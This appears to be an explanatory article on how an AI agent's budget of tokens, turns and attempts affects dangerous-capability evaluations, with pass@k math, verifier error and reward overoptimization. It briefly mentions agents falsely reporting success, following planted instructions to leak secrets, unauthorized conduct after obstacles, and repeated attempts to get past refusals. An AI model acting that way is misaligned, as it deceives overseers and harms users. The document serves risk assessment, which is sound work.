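# Persistence and search budget in assessing the risk of AI agents

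## What an agent's budget is and why risk depends on it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. Its budget is the amount of text processing, actions, attempts, time or money it may use on a task. Developers and government institutes test agents for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before deciding how far to trust or release them. The result depends on the budget as well as the model, because an agent that fails in ten minutes may succeed in ten hours. A longer run also contains more actions, any of which can go wrong. Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, as distinct from the computation used to train it. A cap is a limit on the budget imposed to reduce risk.

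### The loop and its tokens

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or visit a website by itself. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison explains how a surrounding program, the harness, lets it do these things. The harness gives the model a list of tools it can call. When the model writes a request for a tool, such as a terminal command, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the conversation. The model then processes the longer conversation and writes its next request. Each pass through this cycle is a turn, and a run is one continuous attempt at a task.

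*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as a system that makes plans, adapts over many uncertain steps and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. The definition doesn't cover how long the agent runs, which is up to whoever operates the harness. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a harness that had no stopping condition and started a new session whenever the last one ended.

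A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. OpenAI estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. The count includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which the user may never see.

An agent processes far more tokens than it writes, because the model keeps no memory between turns and the harness has to send it the whole conversation each time. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with a coding agent, covering 3,738 turns and 992.5 million tokens. About 95% of those tokens were earlier text that the model read again, or some 260 for each token it wrote. The amount re-read per turn grew 5.3-fold between the start and the end of a session. A token budget is therefore hard to interpret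 without knowing which tokens it counts. The agent wrote only 3.6 million tokens in the ten weeks, so a limit of ten million would have stopped the work within days if it covered all tokens, but would not have been reached if it covered only output. Logs can also be incomplete. In this case, the main session's records left out about nine-tenths of the tokens used by helper agents.

### Forms of budget and how they convert

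An operator can limit tokens, turns, attempts, clock time, money or the number of copies working in parallel. The conversion between these is mostly arithmetic, once one knows how a run grows. The bill for a run is a sum over its turns:

cost = sum over turns of (re-read tokens × re-read price + new input tokens × input price + written tokens × output price)

*An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) lists prices for Anthropic's Sonnet model of $0.30 per million re-read tokens, $3 per million new input tokens and $15 per million written tokens. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The conversation starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each turn takes 30 seconds and adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and a tool returns 1,500. The model reads 20,000 tokens on the first turn, 22,000 on the second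 and 98,000 on the fortieth. Over 40 turns, it reads 2.36 million tokens and writes 20,000. Re-reading costs $0.68, new input $0.29 and writing $0.30.

| Budget | Tokens | Money | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 20 turns | 0.79 million | $0.54 | 10 minutes |
| One run of 40 turns | 2.38 million | $1.27 | 20 minutes |
| One run of 80 turns | 7.96 million | $3.46 | 40 minutes |
| Ten runs of 40 turns, one after another | 23.8 million | $12.73 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
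| Ten runs of 40 turns, all at once | 23.8 million | $12.73 | 20 minutes |

Here, doubling the number of turns in a run roughly triples the tokens it uses. Running copies in parallel saves only time, so a time limit restrains an agent very little unless the number of copies is also limited.

Conversions between units are less exact in practice. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had to compare tests whose publishers had stated limits in different units, so they measured how many tokens their own agents had used when each limit would have applied. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, 250 turns came to about 16 million tokens. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a command-line terminal, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million. The SWE-Bench Pro agents therefore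 used about 64,000 tokens per turn, whereas the engineer's agent averaged about 265,000, so a rate measured on one kind of work should not be applied to another.

An agent's token use also varies between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software repair tasks and found that runs on the same task differed up to 30-fold in tokens. The runs that used more tokens were hardly more accurate, and they contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. This comparison doesn't show whether a larger budget helps, because runs that start badly tend to become long. Measuring the effect of a budget requires changing the limit and comparing the success rates.

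Operators often set several limits together, and the run ends when the agent reaches any one of them. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes an "execution budget" of context (how much text the model can hold at once), turns, tool calls, output tokens and time. When the limits were 24 turns and about 16,000 tokens of context, roughly two-thirds of the software repair attempts reached one of those two limits, while the time limit hardly mattered.

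The same total budget can go into one long run (serial search) or several independent shorter ones (parallel search). Later steps in a serial search can build on earlier ones, while parallel runs each start afresh and only one needs to succeed. Many projects combine the two. Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Over two weeks, they used nearly 2,000 sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents shared their code, so they were not strictly independent. When they reached one large task, compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes, and the extra agents were no help until Carlini found a way to split the task.

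### Insight and trial-and-error

An agent can succeed through insight, which here means having a high chance of choosing the right approach early. It can also succeed through trial and error, making many attempts that each have a low chance of working until one does.

A suitcase with a three-digit lock shows the difference. One person knows the owner, guesses a birthday and opens it on the second try. Another tries every code in order from 000, which takes at most 50 minutes at three seconds a try. Anyone who sees only the open suitcase cannot tell which of them opened it. But if the lock jammed after five wrong tries, the first person would still get in and the second almost certainly would not.

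Coding agents face the same choice. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls them "brute force tools" for finding solutions and gives the example of a slow database query, which an index, a kind of lookup table, may speed up. One agent reads the query, sees which column it searches and adds an index for that column. Another adds an index, times the query, and if it is still slow, removes the index and tries a different one. Both agents end up with the same line of code and pass the same test, so only the record of the run shows which method each one used.

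The difference matters most when someone is considering a cap on tries. Suppose one agent solves a task on its first try 80% of the time, and another has a 2% chance on each independent try. With 80 tries, the second agent also succeeds about 80% of the time. A cap of ten tries lowers its success rate to about 18%, while the first agent still solves the task on its first try 80% of the time.

An agent working by trial and error needs a verifier to know when to stop. A verifier is anything that shows whether an attempt has succeeded, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system). The agent's own report is not sufficient evidence of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Carlini put most of his effort into tests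 and other feedback, because with a poor verifier the agents would have solved the wrong problem. If only the evaluator has access to a verifier, it can be used to score attempts afterwards but not to guide the agent's search.

Real agents seldom rely purely on insight or purely on trial and error. When Carlini's agents were stuck on a fault, they often kept a running list of approaches that had failed. Each entry narrows the remaining options, so the fiftieth try may have a much better chance than the first. An agent can therefore start with blind search and use its budget to reach something close to insight. Conversely, a model that reasons at length before its first action may have already proposed and dropped a dozen approaches, and an observer who counts only actions will think it got the answer at once. Whether a success came from insight or from trial and error is therefore a matter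 of degree, and the answer can depend on what the assessor counts as a try.

### Two effects of budget on risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. An agent's budget affects risk in two ways.

With a larger budget, an agent can test more possible flaws, recover from more dead ends and finish longer chains of steps, so it can complete attacks that it would have abandoned in a short run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a recent model that, with 2.5 million tokens, could reliably complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens extended this to tasks that take about four hours. The added capability matters most when someone wants to use the agent to cause harm, or when the agent itself is pursuing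 a harmful goal.

A larger budget also gives the agent more chances to act outside its task, even when nobody intends harm. One of Carlini's agents, while building a compiler, accidentally issued a command that killed every process of a certain kind on its machine, including its own loop. Willison lists worse possibilities for unattended agents, such as deleting valuable files or leaking secrets to an outsider who has planted instructions where the agent will read them. People often leave agents unattended because approving every command slows trial and error. Suppose one turn in 10,000 contains a harmful action. A run of 40 turns then has a 0.4% chance of containing one, while 2,000 such runs would contain eight harmful actions on average. This assumes a constant rate, which may be wrong because some long runs have ended in unauthorized conduct after the agent met an obstacle.

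Persistence, an agent's tendency to keep trying after failure instead of stopping or reporting that it is stuck, can add to the risk of stray actions even where it adds nothing to ability. Bai and colleagues found that eight models generally used more tokens on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved, in one case by about 2 million tokens per task. The extra tokens led to more actions but no successes. The models probably had no reliable way to recognize that they were stuck.

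A score at a single budget hides both effects. If success was still rising when the test stopped, the score is a lower bound on what the agent could do with a larger budget. A pass or fail mark also doesn't show what the agent did during the test, or what it would have done if the test had run for hours longer. Readers often can't find out what budget was used. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on how evaluators had set up well-known tests, and found that 42 did not state a limit on tokens, 57 did not state a limit on turns, and 57 did not state a limit on cost.

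### The assessor's questions

An assessor who wants to take budget into account has to answer eight questions in order, because a cap chosen before answering the earlier ones is a guess.

1. If one attempt succeeds with a certain probability, how far should repetition raise it?
2. How far does success actually rise when this agent gets more tokens, turns or attempts, and is it still rising at the largest budget tested?
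3. Does the rise come from trying more often, or from a better choice of what to try?
4. Which of the dangerous tasks in question can persistence solve, given the verifiers available to the agent and the cost of a failed try?
5. What does the agent do when a task does not yield: stop, report that it is stuck, or look for a way around its restrictions?
6. How large a budget could a realistic attacker pay for?
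7. Is there a cap that would prevent a worthwhile share of the harm and still leave enough for legitimate work?
8. Would that cap hold against someone who splits a task over several accounts, saves progress between runs, or downloads a model and runs it without the developer's limits?

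## Predicting success from repeated attempts

### One task, many attempts

Suppose an agent attempts a task k times, starting afresh each time, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, which evaluators write as pass@k, is therefore

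pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, 10 attempts give a 9.6% chance of success, 100 give 63% and 300 give 95%. For any small p, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance and 3/p attempts about 95%. The number of attempts needed to reach a chosen probability q is k = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p).

A string of failures is weak evidence that an agent cannot do a task. An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails 100 times in a row 37% of the time. An evaluator who has seen 100 failures and no success can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3%. If it is 1%, someone who can pay for 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

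The formula requires p to stay the same across attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this excludes methods in which later attempts use earlier results, such as repairing code after reading its error messages. p may rise if an agent keeps a list of failed approaches, as Carlini's did, or fall if the agent made a wrong assumption early in a long run. The formula therefore suits parallel search better than serial search, and the gains current agents make from longer runs have to be measured.

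### Why an average success rate is not enough

Dangerous-capability tests usually contain many tasks, and their publishers often report one average success rate. That average doesn't determine how many tasks an agent will solve with repeated attempts. If every task has p = 1%, 100 attempts at each will solve 63% of them. If half the tasks have p = 2% and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each will solve only 43%, and no number of attempts will solve more than 50%. Half of the attempts go to tasks that the agent can't do, and the rest increasingly go to tasks that it would have solved with fewer attempts. For a given average, spreading p more widely across tasks always lowers the share that repeated attempts solve.

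The error can be large with real data. Iyengar (*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 2026) looked at how a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, did on 128 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The model solved a problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96%. The success rates on the individual problems implied only 61%, because there were 44 problems the model almost never solved.

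Switching to another model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different developers, had a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems. Dividing the attempts between the two models raised the share of problems solved by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the gain of about five points expected if their failures had been unrelated. Iyengar also examined 175 agent systems that had each attempted the same 500 software repair tasks, and found 26 tasks that no system had solved.

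### The "Large Language Monkeys" experiment

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to repeated attempts. Its title alludes to the monkeys that type at random until they produce a famous text. The models it tested are now far out of date, but much of the later theory is still based on its data.

The experiment covered five sets of tasks: two of math problems with short answers (GSM8K and MATH), one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming problems and one of real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). For the first four, the researchers generated up to 10,000 independent answers per problem. For the software bugs, they made up to 250 attempts per problem, each a full agent run with tools for reading and editing code. They then counted the problems that at least one attempt had solved.

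On SWE-bench Lite, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. The gains were steepest for the weakest models. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. But repetition didn't always help. None of the Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

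Repeated attempts could also cost less than a single attempt with a stronger model. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per task with GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 24% for $39.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of these gains came from lucky guesses. Many answers to MATH problems are small whole numbers, and a few come up very often. The researchers therefore built a baseline that ignores the question and submits answers from the training set, starting with the most common. With enough guesses, it did better than every Pythia model. They also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model had reached the right answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine.

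Guessing explains less of a stronger model's success. With 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97% of the problems, while the list of common answers solved 73%. Ten answers from the model followed by 990 from the list solved 91%, so about three-quarters of the model's advantage over the list came from its first ten attempts. The comparison somewhat favours the list, because a model often repeats answers and the list never does.

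The objection does not apply to tasks whose solutions are long and specific. No list of common answers contains a patch for a particular program, a formal proof or a working exploit, so the SWE-bench Lite result is unaffected. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline is not directly applicable to free-form or longer outputs, though they expect most of their observations to hold for those outputs too. The objection would matter for a dangerous task that requires only a short, common answer, such as a default password.

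### From exponential decline to a power law

When Brown and colleagues plotted their results, they found that for most models and tasks the success rate S followed a simple curve:

−log S ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. When S is close to 1, −log S is nearly equal to the share of tasks still unsolved. The share of failures therefore falls as a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor, 10^b.

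The power law is puzzling because the probability of failure on any single task is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that each individual task did follow the exponential. The power law appears only in the average across tasks, and only if enough tasks have a very small p.

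The exponent can be derived in a few lines. Let g(p) be the density of tasks at success probability p, so that g(p) dp is the share of tasks with a probability between p and p + dp. The share still unsolved after k attempts is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k g(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When k is large, only tasks with a tiny p contribute to this integral, and for them (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero the density has the form g(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1), with b greater than 0. Substituting u = kp gives

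U(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C × k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

with the integrals now running from 0 to infinity. The last one, written Γ(b), does not depend on k, so the number of attempts enters only through k^(−b). A density that goes as p^(b−1) near zero produces a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows the power law, the density must have this shape.

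After k attempts, an agent has probably solved the tasks whose p is well above 1/k but not those whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k, and how quickly it shrinks as k grows depends on how densely the values of p are packed near zero.

If the density is flat near zero, b is 1 and doubling the attempts halves the failures. In the experiments, b was much smaller. For the Pythia models on MATH, it ranged from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. At b = 0.37, halving the failures takes about 6.5 times as many attempts, and at b = 0.19 it takes nearly 40 times as many.

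The table below compares four imaginary sets of tasks, each with an average p of exactly 1%. In the last set, p follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 29.7, so b = 0.3.

| Spread of p across tasks | Solved with 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 2% | 9.4% | 57% | 95% | 99.5% |
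| Half at 2%, half at 0 | 9.1% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| Many tasks close to 0 (b = 0.3) | 8.4% | 36% | 66% | 83% |

The agent's results on the four sets are almost indistinguishable after ten attempts, but after 1,000 it has solved between half and all of the tasks, depending on the set. Only the second and fourth sets follow a power law. The first has no tasks with a success rate near zero, so its failures fall exponentially with the number of attempts. The third levels off because half of its tasks are impossible for the agent.

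The exponent depends on both the model and the set of tasks, so an exponent measured on one test can't be applied to another. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers include tasks of varying difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to publish regular patterns. A collection of dangerous tasks put together for another purpose may not follow a power law. Repeated attempts to get past models' refusals do follow one, so a persistent user can obtain more than the refusal rate on single attempts suggests.

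### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

An evaluator who has made n attempts at a task, with c successes, can estimate pass@k for any k up to n without a forecast. The obvious way is to put the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but on average this gives too low a result. The standard method is to take every possible group of k attempts from the n and count the share that contain at least one success:

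pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one success in ten attempts and k = 5, this gives 50%, while the obvious method gives 41%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

Beyond n attempts, one has to extrapolate. The common approach plots −log S against k on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues identify several faults in this approach. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the fit gives them equal weight even though some are much less certain than others. The power law also holds only for large k, so a line fitted to the first few dozen attempts may have the wrong slope.

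Schaeffer and colleagues forecast from the spread of difficulty instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Attempt each task the same number of times and record the number of successes.
2. Choose a flexible family of distributions for p and find the member that best matches those records.
3. Put that distribution into the integral for U(k) and calculate the result for any k.

The second step is difficult because after 100 attempts, a task with p = 0.1% and one with p = 0.001% will most likely both show zero successes. The method therefore groups all tasks with no successes together and requires the fitted distribution to place that share of tasks below p = 1/100. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, the method's error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's. The straight-line fit needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much computation to do equally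 well.

Kazdan and colleagues later found that the earlier method distorts the fitted distribution by sorting success rates into bins. Their replacement directly calculates how likely each task's number of successes is under a given distribution, which also allows the number of attempts to differ between tasks. They give more attempts to the hardest tasks, because whether an easy task has a p of 25% or 75% hardly affects the forecast at large k. With 10,000 attempts in total, their forecasts were much closer than the older method's to results based on 10,000 attempts per task. Most of that improvement can't be credited to the extra attempts on hard tasks, which clearly helped on their own only in artificial data.

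Forecasts of success from repeated attempts remain uncertain even with better statistical methods. When Iyengar forecast the results of 8,192 attempts from 32 per task, a method based on the spread of difficulty was off by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and a fitted power law by 2.6. The usual choice for modeling that spread, a beta distribution, gives no task a success rate of exactly zero, so it implies that the agent will eventually solve everything. If some tasks are impossible for the agent, the forecast will be too high at large budgets. A finite number of failures can't show which tasks are impossible, so an assessor should report forecasts both with and without the assumption that the tasks never solved are impossible.

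### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

So far, an attempt has counted as a success if it was right, but in practice someone or something also has to recognize the right answer. A majority vote, for example, can't pick out a right answer that appears only three times in 10,000. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 answers per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. But when the researchers selected one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

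Suppose that a verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and that the agent stops at the first accepted answer. Each attempt produces an answer that is both right and accepted with probability tp. It produces an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). The agent submits a right answer on attempt j if the verifier has rejected the previous j − 1 and the next is right and accepted. Adding this up over N attempts gives

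probability of submitting a right answer = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. Iyengar derives the same formula for a system that picks at random among all accepted answers.

If p = 1%, f = 1% and the verifier accepts every right answer, then s is 1.99%, and about half of the accepted answers are wrong, however many attempts the agent makes. After 100 attempts, there is a 43.5% chance that the agent has submitted a right answer, a 43.1% chance that it has submitted a wrong one and a 13.4% chance that it has submitted nothing. A perfect verifier would raise the chance of a right answer to 63%. With more attempts, that chance would approach 100%, compared with about 50% for the imperfect verifier.

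What matters is the size of f compared with p, as the shares of accepted answers that are wrong show:

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

A test suite that is adequate for an agent that usually succeeds can therefore be nearly worthless for one that relies on thousands of attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this with short programming exercises. The exercises' ordinary tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests showed which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so they couldn't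 have matched it with any number of attempts.

In the same experiment, accepted answers were more likely to be wrong the more attempts they had taken. This is again because tasks vary in difficulty. An agent solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the remaining tasks have a small p, so a larger share of their accepted answers are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues then counted a right program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of 4. Even when they ignored the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. The passes gained at the largest budgets are therefore the ones evaluators most need to check by hand.

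Iyengar reports that, on similar exercises, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This may look like the opposite result, but Iyengar gives the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, while the other study gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 80%, Iyengar's acceptance rates would make 12% of the weak model's accepted programs wrong, and 7% of the strong one's. A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes fewer of them. An evaluator who changes the model should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again.

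Adding more verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to 500 MATH problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate hardly changed. On difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine judgments added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate when there were 64 answers to choose from.

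Verifiers also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of 122 programming problems on solutions known to be correct, and for 35 of the problems at least one such solution failed. This kind of error does less damage when there are many attempts, because it has the same effect as a lower p, and more attempts can make up for it. With few attempts, it can make using a verifier worse than using none. Iyengar describes an agent that repaired 32.5% of software faults in one run, but only 25.1% when a language model had to approve the repair first.

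The limit on success applies when the verifier accepts some wrong answers and the agent can submit only one answer. It does not apply to a proof checker, which accepts essentially no wrong proofs. It also does not apply to an attacker who can try each accepted exploit on the real target and see which ones work. If half of the accepted exploits fail, the attacker needs to try about two for each success. The advantage of repeated tries shrinks if the target's defenders notice failed attempts.

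### Picking the highest score

Some verifiers score answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. The usual procedure is then best-of-n selection, which means producing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. A common example of such a verifier is a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer.

The effect of the selection can be measured as a divergence (specifically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from that of the model's ordinary answers. To calculate it, rank the ordinary answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The highest of n ranks has the density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the selected answers:

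divergence = ∫ n u^(n−1) × log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each further tenfold increase adds about 2.3. The formula assumes that no two answers have the same score. Ties weaken the selection, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as an upper limit.

A high score can mean that an answer is good or that the verifier has overrated it. As the number of answers grows, error tends to account for more of the top score. Suppose that one answer in 500 is bad but earns full marks because of some feature, such as great length. The chance of at least one such answer is 2% among ten answers and 86% among 1,000. These figures come from 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is now the probability of hitting a flaw in the verifier, so a larger search raises the chance of finding flaws just as it raises the chance of finding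 right answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers required, so they let a large reward model stand in for the true quality of an answer and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers by the small models' scores and looked at what the large model made of them. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell, following the curve

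true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The researchers proposed this curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so selection could go further before quality declined.

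The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so the gain declines slowly after its peak. If α/β is 5, for example, the gain peaks at about 1,400 answers but would not disappear until about 200 billion. An operator who chooses n somewhat too large loses little, at least if the curve holds that far.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores no longer track quality. Random error in the scores isn't enough to explain the decline. They show that if the error is independent of quality and both are normally distributed, a higher score still means a better answer on average, though by less than the score suggests.

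Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An operator with a small sample of reliably graded answers can therefore search for the best n without worrying about several peaks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds a rise and fall with newer reward models under ordinary best-of-n selection, but quality kept improving with n once the researchers marked down scores that were likely to be unreliable.

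Choosing the answer with the highest score works better than using a simple accept-or-reject judgment on some tasks and worse on others. Iyengar compared the two methods on answers that a combination of verifiers had already scored. On MATH problems, choosing the highest score gave the right answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges selected the answer. On the difficult science questions, it gave the right answer only about 43% of the time, less often than using a single judgment from one of those judges.

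## Measuring how success rises with budget

The formula for repeated attempts doesn't cover a single long run, in which later steps build on earlier ones, so an evaluator has to measure how much a larger budget helps. The resulting success curve shows the success rate at every budget for one model on one set of tasks.

### The procedure

An evaluator can plot the whole curve of success against budget from one set of long runs. If an agent first solves a task after 3 million tokens, it would have failed under a limit of 2 million and succeeded under a limit of 4 million, so the evaluator doesn't need to run it again at each limit. The steps below follow the method of McFadyen and colleagues.

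1. Choose tasks that have a reliable verifier and range from easy to very hard for the agent. If all the tasks are easy, the curve reaches the top long before the large budgets.
2. Set the token limit well above the usual one. McFadyen and colleagues went 10 to 1,000 times above common defaults.
3. Have the harness summarize old context, so that a run can continue after the conversation has outgrown what the model can hold at once. In their study, the model wrote a summary of its earlier turns whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.
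4. Run each task several times. They used five runs.
5. Record the total number of tokens each run had used when it first succeeded.
6. For every budget t, calculate the share of runs that had succeeded by then, and plot it with the budget on a logarithmic axis.
7. Calculate the slope over the last doubling of the budget, to see whether the curve has flattened.

In symbols, with L for the token limit,

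S(t) = runs that first succeeded within t tokens / all runs

slope at the limit = (S(L) − S(L/2)) / log₁₀(2)

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if its slope is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks five times each with a limit of 10 million tokens, and 240 of the 500 runs succeed by 5 million tokens and 250 by 10 million. The success rate rises from 48% to 50% over the last doubling, so the slope is 2/log₁₀(2), or 6.6 points per tenfold increase. The curve is still rising by this standard, although a two-point gain may look small.

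A measured slope can cross the threshold of 1 by chance. The threshold corresponds to a rise of 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget, which is one and a half runs out of 500. With only 60 runs, a single success during that doubling produces a slope of 5.5. The evaluator should therefore calculate a margin of error for the slope as well as for the success rate.

Measuring success at many points in one long run also assumes that the agent would work the same way under any limit. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, says this may be false, since people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. It recommends telling the agent its budget and how its work will be scored, but notes that nobody knows how large the effect is. An evaluator interested in one budget, such as a proposed cap, can check the curve at that point with separate runs in which the agent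 knows its limit.

### Twelve models on seven tests

McFadyen and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six of these on the five main tests: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The tests were TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many academic fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations, which a judge model scores against criteria written by physicians). All the agents used the same simple harness.

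For the other two tests, the researchers reused AISI's data on cyberattacks. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. In these tasks, an agent has to break into a small system and find a hidden string of characters. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (a cyber range), with up to 100 million tokens per run.

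On the main tests, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition, it learned only that each answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first right one. In both conditions, a run succeeded if any of its answers was right, except on HealthBench, which gives partial credit, where the best answer counted. The harness also ended a run when a judge model found that the agent had submitted the same answer three times in a row.

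The table shows the average gain for the six models, with both conditions combined, when the limit rises from the largest in common use to the one in the study. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two limits.

| Test | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
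| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading, because the limit rose by only 37% and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, the limit rose more than 600-fold, but all six had levelled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have levelled off because they lack the medical knowledge, but that the harness or the judge could also be responsible.

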